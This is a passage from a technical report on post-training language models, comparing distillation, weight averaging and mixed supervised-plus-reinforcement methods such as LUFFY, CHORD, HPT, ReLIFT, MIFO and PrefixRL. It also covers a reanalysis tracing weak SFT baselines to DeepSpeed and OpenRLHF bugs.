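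Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval, and knowledge of the documents improved as well. But replay had already prevented most of the damage, since training on documents alone lowered the score by 40 points. The published results do not include distillation from the model trained on documents alone. The loss also came from supervised training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repairing damage from reinforcement learning.

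The choice of teacher and prompts limits what distillation can do. If the student has just learned new mathematics skills, using an earlier model as the teacher on mathematics prompts would train it to give them up. Prompts for the old skills avoid this as long as those skills don't overlap with mathematics. A specialist teacher can add new skills, and RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a pipeline with more than ten such teachers. But a teacher with a higher score is not necessarily useful. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student has already met in training.

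An earlier version of the same model should meet the first of these conditions easily. The second fits recovery less well, since the student once had the lost skill, but the Qwen3-8B experiment still worked. The condition may therefore apply mainly to learning new skills. The token-by-token method is also brittle on long responses, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a later study. This would affect reasoning models most, because they write at great length.

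### Averaging weights from before and after training

Weight averaging requires neither replay data nor a change to the training run. The developer keeps the parameters $\theta_0$ from before training, trains as usual to get $\theta_1$, and combines the two:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, each parameter ends up halfway between its old and new values. The developer can test several values of $\alpha$ and choose one. Unlike the logit averaging described earlier, this leaves only one model to run.

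Averaging helps if most of the new skill appears early along the path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and most of the forgetting comes late. Suppose a model a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path has $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the reward gain and $\alpha^2$ of the forgetting. The halfway model then has 75% of the gain and 25% of the forgetting. The actual curves may differ, and if they bend the other way, the halfway model has most of the forgetting and little of the gain.

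Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other methods they tried, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. They started from an instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and trained it mainly with rejection sampling, keeping only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Tests with PPO led to similar conclusions. Averaging still lowered the reward, as did every other method that reduced forgetting.

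Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit to differences in the features that the two models use. If each feature sometimes fails, a combination of models that rely on different features can be more reliable than either one. They expected this to help most in the lower layers, where different tasks share basic representations of words, and averaging those layers did improve both the reward and the older skills. They therefore developed a version that chooses a separate $\alpha$ for each of several parts of the network, which improved the trade-off further.

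The older skills in these tests were common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation. None of the tests measured checkable constraints, and the main model was small and did not produce long chains of reasoning. More recent evidence from SFT is also less favourable to averaging. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, compared averaging with several other methods, and none fully removed the trade-off between new and old skills. A method that reweights the loss on individual tokens consistently did better than averaging. Lowering the learning rate also prevented much of the damage to old skills while keeping similar performance on the new task, which makes it a sensible first step before trying more complicated methods.

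## Training on expert demonstrations during reinforcement learning

Expert demonstrations can teach a model something new, whereas replay, distillation from an earlier model and weight averaging all help it keep what it can already do. If a model fails a competition problem in all eight rollouts, they form a zero-signal group and the problem adds nothing to the policy gradient. With a correct solution from a stronger model, the update can make that solution more likely.

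Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on such problems in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, for 120 steps with each method. They sorted 1,000 validation questions by how many of eight attempts the original model got right. Reinforcement learning did better on questions with at least three correct attempts, while SFT did better on questions with none. But SFT made the model fail some questions it had previously solved.

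A model may be able to solve a question even if it fails eight times. If it solves the question 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Some of the hardest questions may therefore need more rollouts rather than a demonstration.

### LUFFY: a demonstration in the rollout group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which puts a demonstration into the GRPO group as if the model had written it. Each group contains seven rollouts and one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The researchers used about 45,000 mathematics problems and discarded solutions that a checker marked wrong or that were longer than 8,192 tokens.

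If all seven rollouts fail and the demonstration is correct, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{demonstration}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.331}\approx+2.65,\qquad A_{\text{rollout}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.331}\approx-0.38.$$

The update makes the demonstration more likely and the seven wrong answers less likely. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO in not dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages were +0.875 for the demonstration and −0.125 for each wrong answer.

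The demonstration loses influence as the model improves. If four of the seven rollouts succeed, the demonstration's normalised advantage drops to about +0.77, the same as that of each correct rollout. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from the demonstration. LUFFY therefore shifts from imitation to exploration separately for each problem, without a schedule.

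GRPO also multiplies each token's advantage by a probability ratio. For a token in a demonstration, the denominator should be the probability that DeepSeek-R1 gave it, but DeepSeek-R1 and the model being trained divide text into tokens differently. So LUFFY sets the denominator to 1, a shortcut that Lv and colleagues point out is biased. The ratio then equals $u$, the current model's probability for the token. Since $\nabla u=u\,\nabla\log u$, the token's log-probability gradient is weighted by $u$ times the advantage.

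A token with a probability of 0.9 then counts 90 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01. Training mostly reinforces tokens the model was already likely to produce and barely teaches it the unlikely ones, which may include the step it was missing. Yan and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster with this version than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the rollouts soon became nearly identical.

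They corrected this with a shaping function, which replaces $u$ in the objective with

$$f(u)=\frac{u}{u+0.1}.$$

The weight on the log-probability gradient, before the advantage, becomes

$$u\,f'(u)=\frac{0.1\,u}{(u+0.1)^2}.$$

With shaping, the weight is about 0.083 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.09 for a token with a probability of 0.9, so the two tokens have almost equal weight. Without shaping, their weights would be 0.01 and 0.9. The shaped weight peaks at 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and still approaches zero as the token's probability approaches zero.

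### What LUFFY gained

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
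| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues claim that LUFFY beats previous reinforcement methods by 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 points on the other tests. Those figures compare it with the best models that other teams had published. LUFFY's lead over the team's own reinforcement learning run on the same data was 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 points on the other tests. LUFFY also beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but several claims of this kind relied on flawed supervised baselines, which the next section covers.

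Adding a demonstration to the group did not help by itself. Without shaping, the mathematics average was 44.4, slightly below the 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. Shaping raised it to 47.8, and removing PPO's clip from the model's own rollouts raised it to 50.1. Neither change improved ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations, so the benefit seems to come from combining them with demonstrations. The researchers tried five values for the constant in the shaping function, and the best, 0.1, gave the 50.1 reported in the main results. They therefore seem to have compared the values on the test benchmarks, which would make LUFFY look slightly better than it is.

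LUFFY's clearest advantage was on problems that were too hard for the model. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on an easier set of problems, with DeepSeek-R1 solutions of up to about 2,000 tokens, and a harder set, with solutions of up to about 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easier set, but its training reward collapsed to zero on the harder one. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both. Llama's scores were still modest. After training on the easier set, it averaged 13.2% on the six mathematics benchmarks with LUFFY, compared with 9.6% with reinforcement learning alone.

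The model trained with LUFFY also picked up the expert's style. Yan and colleagues used BLEU to compare responses to 1,000 new problems with DeepSeek-R1's. The score was 8.8 for reinforcement learning alone, 44.8 for LUFFY and 57.5 for SFT. On the mathematics benchmarks, LUFFY's responses averaged 2,832 tokens, compared with 4,646 for the SFT model. The researchers describe this as selective imitation, but LUFFY's BLEU score is much closer to SFT's than to that of reinforcement learning alone.

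### CHORD: a supervised loss that fades

CHORD keeps the demonstrations out of the rollout group and trains on them with a separate loss. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, designed it after observing how SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell during the first few epochs as the model lost its own way of solving problems, rose above its starting level as the model learned the expert's, and slipped again as it overfit to a limited set of examples. They call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit".

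Running SFT before reinforcement learning therefore requires the developer to stop at the right moment. CHORD replaces the switch with a gradual change in the combined loss:

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The weight $\mu$ starts high and then decays to a small value, so the model learns mostly from the expert at first. This schedule is meant to reduce the expert's influence before the model overfits. Running SFT and then reinforcement learning amounts to setting $\mu$ to 1 and later to 0, while methods that alternate between the two raise and lower $\mu$ repeatedly.

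The formula resembles that of PPO-ptx, but the demonstrations cover the same kind of task as the reward. In the mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 problems for SFT and a separate 20,000 for reinforcement learning. Unlike in LUFFY, a demonstration therefore never shows the model how to solve the problem its rollouts have just failed, so the model has to apply the expert's general methods to different problems.

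The schedule alone did not prevent the initial drop in reward. The model also took over the expert's verbose style completely and lost its own conciseness. CHORD therefore has a second version that gives every demonstration token its own weight. If the model gives the token a probability of $p$, the weight is

$$\phi=p\,(1-p).$$

This weight is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. Very unlikely tokens get little weight because learning them would disrupt the model's existing behavior. Very likely tokens also get little weight because strengthening them would make the model overconfident and stop it from exploring. Zhang and colleagues saw entropy rise sharply when they mixed in demonstrations with equal token weights, and collapse when they weighted each token by $p$ alone.

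The table shows the weights on a token's log-probability gradient. These weights can only be compared within a row, because each method also multiplies its weights by an advantage or a loss coefficient.

| Token's probability | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LUFFY without shaping | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LUFFY with shaping | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
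| CHORD with token weights | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

LUFFY gives unlikely expert tokens more relative weight than CHORD does. With LUFFY's shaping, a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 has about 60% of the weight of a token at 0.5, compared with 4% in CHORD. Yan and colleagues see such tokens as examples of skills the model lacks, while Zhang and colleagues are concerned that training on them could damage its existing skills. Both can be right, because an unlikely token may begin a new line of reasoning or merely reflect the expert's phrasing, and neither formula distinguishes these cases. A developer who wants to protect an assistant's existing behaviour has more reason to choose CHORD's weights.

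Zhang and colleagues report that CHORD beat LUFFY, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and other existing methods. The decaying schedule alone gave notable gains over that two-stage approach. They tested mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the use of software tools with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They tuned the SFT baseline's learning rate and number of epochs and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, which should favour the baseline. Both experiments used an expert whose style differed greatly from the model's, the case in which CHORD should help most.

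### HPT's unified gradient

Instead of mixing two kinds of update, a program can choose between them according to the model's results. Lv and colleagues propose such a method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), and base it on a formula that covers both SFT and reinforcement learning:

$$\text{gradient}=\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\hat A\cdot\nabla\pi_\theta.$$

The gradient $\nabla\pi_\theta$, which is the same in every method, is the direction that raises the probability of a response or of one token in it. The advantage $\hat A$ determines whether to raise or lower that probability and how strongly. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability that rescales the step. Despite the notation, it is not the frozen reference model used in the KL penalty. The mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 where a mechanism such as PPO's clipping turns the gradient off,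 and 1 elsewhere.

| Method | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\hat A$ | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Probability under the current model | 1 | None |
| GRPO | Probability under the model that wrote the rollout | Reward relative to the group | PPO's clip |
| LUFFY's demonstrations, without shaping | 1 | Reward relative to a group that includes the demonstration | None |

SFT uses the gradient introduced at the start of this report, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which equals $\nabla\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_\theta$. This division makes a large difference for rare tokens. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.01, SFT multiplies $\nabla\pi_\theta$ by 100, while LUFFY without shaping multiplies it by 1, before the advantage is applied. This explains why SFT can teach unfamiliar material quickly and why it can disrupt a model.

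Lv and colleagues argue that each choice trades bias against variance. Dividing by the current probability of the model's own samples gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the policy gradient. Clipping reduces the noise but discards some large updates that may be useful. Setting the denominator to 1 keeps the numbers stable but adds bias. They conclude that no combination is best for every model and problem, so training should adapt to how well the model is doing. The formula is useful for classifying methods, but it doesn't determine when to switch between them, and HPT's rule for switching comes from experiments.

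### Choosing the update by results: HPT and ReLIFT

For each problem, HPT generates eight rollouts and computes the share $P$ that are correct. It then uses the loss

$$L=\begin{cases}L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P\le\gamma,\\ L_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if } P>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is 0 for the Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. With a threshold of 0, the model learns from a demonstration only if all eight rollouts fail. On the photosynthesis prompt, HPT with this threshold would train on a three-sentence demonstration if no rollout had exactly three sentences, and would use GRPO otherwise. The share of SFT updates fell during training as the models improved, and it fell later for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than for a 7-billion-parameter one.

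On the six mathematics benchmarks used to evaluate LUFFY, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.7 when trained with HPT, 49.8 with LUFFY, 46.5 with SFT followed by GRPO, and 43.1 with GRPO alone. Lv and colleagues emphasise a seven-point gain over LUFFY on AIME 2024, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems.

More supervision lowered the smaller Qwen model's average, from 41.9 with a threshold of 0 to about 39 with thresholds of 1/8 and 2/8. One success in eight already gives GRPO a signal, and adding a demonstration may interfere with the model's own exploration. Lv and colleagues also tried replacing SFT with an off-policy update like LUFFY's whenever the rollouts failed. The average dropped to 38.1, so SFT worked better in this design.

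To test whether HPT taught the model anything new, the researchers generated 2,048 solutions per problem on three benchmarks and estimated the chance that at least one of up to 1,024 attempts would be correct. HPT scored highest with many attempts, ahead of both SFT and GRPO. This is better evidence of new abilities than a higher score on a single attempt, which could come from making existing solutions more reliable.

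Lv and colleagues' evidence on forgetting is weaker. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, HPT solved 58 that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved 15 that HPT missed. They take the low count of 15 as a sign that HPT preserves existing abilities, but this compares two trained models and doesn't measure what either one lost in training. HPT also solved 43 problems that LUFFY missed and missed 16 that LUFFY solved, a net gain of 27, yet in the main results the two methods differ by only 0.8 points, or four problems.

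Ma and colleagues' ReLIFT responds to the same failures but delays training on them. During GRPO, it finds questions on which every rollout failed, obtains a solution to each from a stronger model or a person, checks the final answer, and stores the question and solution in a buffer. When the buffer holds enough examples for a batch, ReLIFT trains the model on them for one SFT step and returns to GRPO. The SFT loss includes an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from concentrating too much probability on the demonstrated wording.

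A developer using ReLIFT needs demonstrations only for the questions the model fails. The main run used 8,640 of the roughly 46,000 available demonstrations. Ma and colleagues report an average of 52.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They say this is 6.7 points above previous reinforcement methods and better than both LUFFY and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

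### How SFT can overwrite reinforcement, and MIFO's answer

When training alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning, the SFT phase includes no test of whether the model can still solve the problems it has just learned through reinforcement. If fitting the demonstrations and solving those problems depend on the same parameters, a large SFT update can undo a small reinforcement update. The model may relearn the lost solutions in the next reinforcement phase, but this uses rollouts.

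*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* proposes a method, MIFO, to prevent this. The paper starts from the finding, described earlier, that SFT moves the parameters much further than reinforcement learning does. Two experiments tested how much of that movement the model needs.

In one experiment, the researchers set a random half of the gradient components to zero at every training step. This lowered the final average score by 0.7 points for SFT and 4.2 points for reinforcement learning. In the other, they trained normally and then reversed a random half of the total parameter changes. The SFT model's score fell from 29.3 to 28.4, while the reinforcement learning model's fell from 35.5 to 29.9. SFT appears to spread its changes over many parameters that it doesn't need, whereas reinforcement learning makes smaller changes that matter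 more. It should therefore be possible to restrict SFT without losing much of what it teaches.

MIFO alternates between GRPO and SFT, as ReLIFT does, and limits the SFT phase in three ways:

- **Problems.** The SFT buffer takes only problems on which the model's accuracy is at or below a threshold. Unlike in ReLIFT, the threshold can be above zero.
- **Tokens.** The loss counts only the positions in each demonstration where the model is most uncertain about the next token, measured by entropy.
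- **Parameters.** After each reinforcement phase, the program measures how far each block of parameters has moved. It freezes the blocks that moved furthest during the next SFT phase, then releases them. A running average lets earlier phases count as well.

A model's entropy can be low even when it gives the expert's token a low probability. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and the demonstration continues with a different word. Entropy is low because nearly all the probability is on one word, so MIFO skips the expert's token. This preserves the model's existing behavior, but it can also leave a confident mistake uncorrected.

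The table shows what each part contributed with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as an average over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.0 |
| Alternating phases, as in ReLIFT | 34.0 |
| With parameter freezing | 38.4 |
| With selected tokens | 39.2 |
| With both (MIFO) | 40.0 |

Freezing and token selection each helped considerably, but adding freezing to token selection gained only 0.8 points. Token selection also reduced the size of the SFT updates in most layers. These results are consistent with the overwriting explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would be to check which problems the model could solve before and after each SFT phase, with and without freezing.

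With the 7-billion-parameter model, MIFO averaged 54.3, compared with 54.1 for SRFT, the previous best. MIFO used 1.5% as much SFT data as SRFT and 20.4% as much reinforcement data. It used 5.8% as much SFT data as LUFFY, but about the same amount as ReLIFT. Most of the reduction in SFT data therefore seems to come from training on demonstrations only for problems that are hard for the model. Freezing and token selection improved what the model learned from that data.

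The scores also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers replaced the training template with a simpler one, MIFO's average fell by about ten points, but MIFO still beat the other methods under the same conditions.

### Comparing scores across the papers

Like LUFFY, SRFT (2025) compares demonstrations and rollouts within one group. It also trains on the demonstrations with an SFT loss and adjusts the balance according to the model's entropy.

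SRFT's scores vary greatly depending on who measured them. Lv and colleagues reimplemented SRFT because the official code was not public, and their version scored barely higher than GRPO. The MIFO researchers tested the model that SRFT's developers released, and it scored almost as high as MIFO. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B over the five mathematics benchmarks that these papers share.

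| Method | Tests by Yan and colleagues | Tests by Lv and colleagues | Tests in the MIFO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.7 | 44.1 | 44.9 |
| LUFFY | 52.6 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| SRFT | – | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| ReLIFT | – | – | 50.2 |
| HPT | – | 54.1 | – |
| MIFO | – | – | 54.2 |

HPT's lead of almost ten points over SRFT nearly disappears if the released model replaces the reimplementation. LUFFY's average varies by 3.5 points between papers, more than the gap between the best results for HPT, SRFT and MIFO. The table supports the claim that demonstrations improved mathematics scores over reinforcement learning alone in these experiments, but it can't establish which of the stronger methods is best.

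### What the methods may do to instruction-following

None of these papers includes an instruction-following benchmark such as IFEval in its main comparisons. LUFFY, HPT, ReLIFT and MIFO report scores on mathematics and on a few tests of knowledge and reasoning, mostly multiple-choice. CHORD adds a tool-use benchmark, which requires the model to write calls in a precise format but does not test the range of constraints that users set. Yan and colleagues mention Fu and colleagues' finding that reasoning training can impair instruction-following and suggest more comprehensive rewards as a remedy, but do not test for the problem.

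The omission is more serious because most of the experiments began with Qwen2.5-Math models without instruction tuning, which had little ability to follow instructions. Even a method that badly damages this ability could look harmless when tested on them. CHORD and one of LUFFY's additional experiments started from instruction-tuned models, but LUFFY reported only mathematics scores for that experiment. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered the mathematics average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.4 to 29.0, while LUFFY raised it to 40.7.

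There is reason to expect these methods to harm instruction following somewhat, because they bring reasoning traces into the reinforcement stage. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on such traces lowered IFEval scores far more than GRPO did. In the earlier example, the model must solve an equation in under 100 words, and the verifier checks only the solution. If every rollout fails and the demonstration is correct but 2,000 words long, LUFFY gives the demonstration its largest advantage and HPT trains on it with full weight, so both push the model to ignore the limit.

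A developer can reduce this risk by checking the demonstrations against every constraint in the prompt. In LUFFY, a verifier that also counts words would give the long demonstration a reward of 0, so the demonstration would no longer receive a positive advantage. HPT and CHORD do not score demonstrations during training, so the developer would have to filter the demonstrations beforehand. Neither step protects the model's ability to follow instructions that are missing from the training prompts, so the developer still needs replay or a separate reward for those.

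### Starting from part of a demonstration

A model can also use a demonstration without imitating it. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model the opening of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. The reward depends on the final answer as usual, but the update uses only the tokens that the current model writes.

Giving the model the first part of a solution restores the learning signal by making success more likely. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so less than 1% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If the model is given the first six steps, it succeeds once in 16 attempts, and 40% of groups contain a success.

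Setlur and colleagues selected 1,000 mathematics problems on which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times in a row. They kept sampling from the model until it found a correct solution to each. Then they cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained on the resulting 3,000 partly solved problems together with the 1,000 originals.

The model has to solve complete problems after training, so the method works only if the model also learns to produce the parts it was given during training. Setlur and colleagues found that training only on partly solved problems still improved accuracy on the original problems, though the improvement took longer to appear when the supplied openings were very long. They call this improvement "back-generalization" and attribute it to the representations that the model shares between the two kinds of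 prompt.

On one problem, about 90% of the model's responses initially used a theorem that appeared in many of the openings. Training reduced the use of that theorem and increased the use of a different approach, which had appeared in under 2% of responses, so the model did not simply memorise the openings. An SFT loss on the same solutions would have kept pushing the model towards the theorem.

Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL reached the same training reward as SFT followed by reinforcement learning with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher on the training problems and 12 points higher on AIME 2025. PrefixRL also beat LUFFY on new competition problems. It worked about equally well when the openings came from a Qwen model, so the solutions don't need to be in the style of the model being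 trained.

They also prove that any policy that is optimal for the original and extra problems combined is also optimal for the original problems alone, provided that the given solutions are correct and some policy the model can represent could reproduce them. However, the proof applies only to optimal policies, and a real training run stops well before reaching one.

Setlur and colleagues' results complicate the claim that demonstrations encourage exploration. In their experiments, SFT before reinforcement learning caused entropy to fall dramatically, whereas Lv and colleagues found higher entropy when they mixed in SFT, and Zhang and colleagues found a sharp rise. The difference may be due to the data. Setlur and colleagues trained on a small set of the model's own solutions, which it could memorise, while the other teams used thousands of solutions from a model with a very different style.

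PrefixRL never trains the model to reproduce an expert's text, so it avoids the most direct way demonstrations can damage instruction-following. But a given opening can still make an instruction impossible to follow. If the prompt sets a limit of 100 words and the opening has 300, every continuation breaks the limit. The published experiments cover only mathematics, so they don't show how the method affects such constraints. Prefix-RFT (2025) also has the model continue a demonstration, but it trains on tokens from the opening too, so the model is still partly trained to imitate the expert.

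## Whether mixed training beats supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Most papers on mixed-policy training, including the one on LUFFY, report that it beats the two-stage pipeline of SFT on the demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. In April 2026 a team at the ETH AI Center in Zurich disputed these comparisons. They found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in several papers, and that a correctly trained two-stage pipeline did better at mathematics than all five mixed methods they examined.

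### Two faults in the SFT software

A batch of 64 long demonstrations rarely fits in GPU memory, so the training program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients together and updates the model once. DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models, can save more memory by keeping the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory, which requires copying the gradients there from the GPU.

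With this option switched on, DeepSpeed copied the gradient of the first micro-batch and dropped the rest. If a batch has four micro-batches of 16 demonstrations, the program still computes the loss on all 64, but only 16 affect the update. Over three passes through the data, each demonstration would contribute to an update less than once on average. The fault is easy to miss because training doesn't crash and the loss still falls.

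Alexis Limozin, one of the Zurich researchers, wrote the fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. He notes that a commenter had already pointed out the problem. An earlier fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, had introduced the bug while correcting a step counter that started at 1 instead of 0. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* later fixed a related error that kept only the last of several gradients.

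The other fault was in OpenRLHF, a post-training framework that uses DeepSpeed. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the token losses on GPU $k$, $n_k$ the number of tokens there, and $D$ the number of GPUs. OpenRLHF computed the left-hand expression when it should have computed the right-hand one:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{S_k}{n_k}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

Suppose one GPU holds a demonstration of 8,000 tokens and another holds one of 1,000. The faulty version gives each demonstration half the weight, so a token in the short one counts eight times as much as a token in the long one. The correct version weights all 9,000 tokens equally. The fault reduces the influence of long demonstrations, which are often solutions to harder problems.

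The Zurich team reproduced both faults with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT alone averaged 48.3 in mathematics with the faulty software and 54.0 with both faults fixed. The DeepSpeed fault caused most of the difference.

The faults affected the comparison unevenly because they were in general SFT software. The LUFFY paper trained its SFT baseline with OpenRLHF, and the ReLIFT paper used Llama-Factory, another framework that relies on DeepSpeed. Both trained their mixed methods with separate reinforcement learning code. The Prefix-RFT paper took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper, so the faults affected those too.

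The evidence is weaker for the other papers. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. The HPT paper gives few details of its SFT settings, and ReLIFT's exact configuration was not released, so the Zurich team had to assume that both baselines went through the faulty code. The faults may not fully explain why LUFFY's baseline was weak either. The LUFFY paper reported 44.1 for SFT alone, four points below the Zurich team's deliberately faulty run, which suggests that other training or test settings also mattered.

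### The corrected scores

For the main comparison, the Zurich team used a third framework, verl, which had neither fault. They trained for three epochs on about 46,000 demonstrations, then ran 500 steps of a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. They also tried a short version with 50 reinforcement steps and five times the learning rate. The table gives average scores. The other tests cover science and general knowledge.

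| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 62.5 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning beat the best mixed method in mathematics by 3.8 points on Qwen and by 22.2 points on Llama. On Llama, even SFT alone scored 12 points higher than HPT, a mixed method. But SRFT, another mixed method, outscored the two-stage pipeline by 2.6 points on the other tests.

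Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved the Qwen model's scores on the other tests. Much of the gain came from GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The SFT model scored 24.6%, about what guessing would give, and the short reinforcement run raised this to 39.6%. The SFT model's score may have understated its knowledge of science because it could not always express that knowledge in the required format.

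The team attribute the pipeline's advantage to how often the model earns a reward. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, whereas under LUFFY and ReLIFT it never got above 30% in 500 steps. When successes are rare, the model learns little from most rollouts and has to learn almost entirely from the demonstrations. In the pipeline, the model first learns to solve many of the problems through SFT, so reinforcement learning has plenty of successes and failures to compare.

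The pipeline also used more demonstrations. Three epochs over 46,000 solutions amount to 138,000 demonstrations, compared with 64,000 in a LUFFY run and about 8,800 in a ReLIFT run. Some of the pipeline's advantage could therefore come from more imitation rather than from separating the two stages. Giving the mixed methods the same number of demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.

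### The compute comparison

The Zurich team estimated training compute in FLOPs, or floating-point arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ FLOPs and training on it takes about $6N$. A demonstration token therefore takes about $6N$ FLOPs, while a rollout token takes about $8N$ because the model must generate it before training on it. Reinforcement learning also needs several rollouts for each problem.

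| Training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement | $3.63\times10^{19}$ |
| LUFFY | $6.65\times10^{19}$ |
| ReLIFT | $8.76\times10^{19}$ |

SFT accounts for about two-thirds of the short pipeline's compute. The short pipeline used just over half as much compute as LUFFY and still scored 2.4 points above SRFT in mathematics. The full run achieved the best score, 57.0, but the same formula puts its compute at about $14.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, more than twice LUFFY's. The evidence thus supports the claim that SFT followed by reinforcement learning can score somewhat higher than the mixed methods with less compute, or higher still with more compute than they use.

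These estimates also exclude the cost of obtaining demonstrations. A developer who already has 46,000 solutions can ignore that cost, but one who has to pay experts to write them may prefer ReLIFT, which needs far fewer.

### How far the result reaches

The Zurich team used published scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT instead of retraining them. In the Llama comparison, those scores came from a different prompt template, and the MIFO results showed that a change of template alone can shift scores considerably. The team did rerun LUFFY and ReLIFT, but with a single random seed each, and both scored below their published results.

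The 3.8-point lead on Qwen is less secure than it looks, because LUFFY's average has varied between papers by almost as much. The result on Llama is much harder to attribute to test settings, and Llama is the kind of weak starting model that demonstrations are supposed to help most.

All the training used mathematics problems and models with seven or eight billion parameters. The team did not try mixed-policy training on top of a well-trained SFT model, which they say might bring further gains. They showed that the published evidence for replacing the SFT-then-RL pipeline was unsound, but they did not show that mixing never helps.

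Some of the original claims still hold. A faulty SFT baseline doesn't affect the gains that Yan and colleagues highlight for LUFFY, because those gains are over earlier reinforcement methods. Similarly, *SRFT* reports a 9.0% gain on five mathematics benchmarks over reinforcement learning that starts directly from the pretrained model. Demonstrations seem to help compared with reinforcement learning alone, but a developer who has good demonstrations can usually run SFT first.

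Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning outperformed methods that combine the two throughout training. They questioned whether results obtained with only about 46,000 demonstrations would hold at larger scale, and argued that extensive SFT gives reinforcement learning a better starting model.

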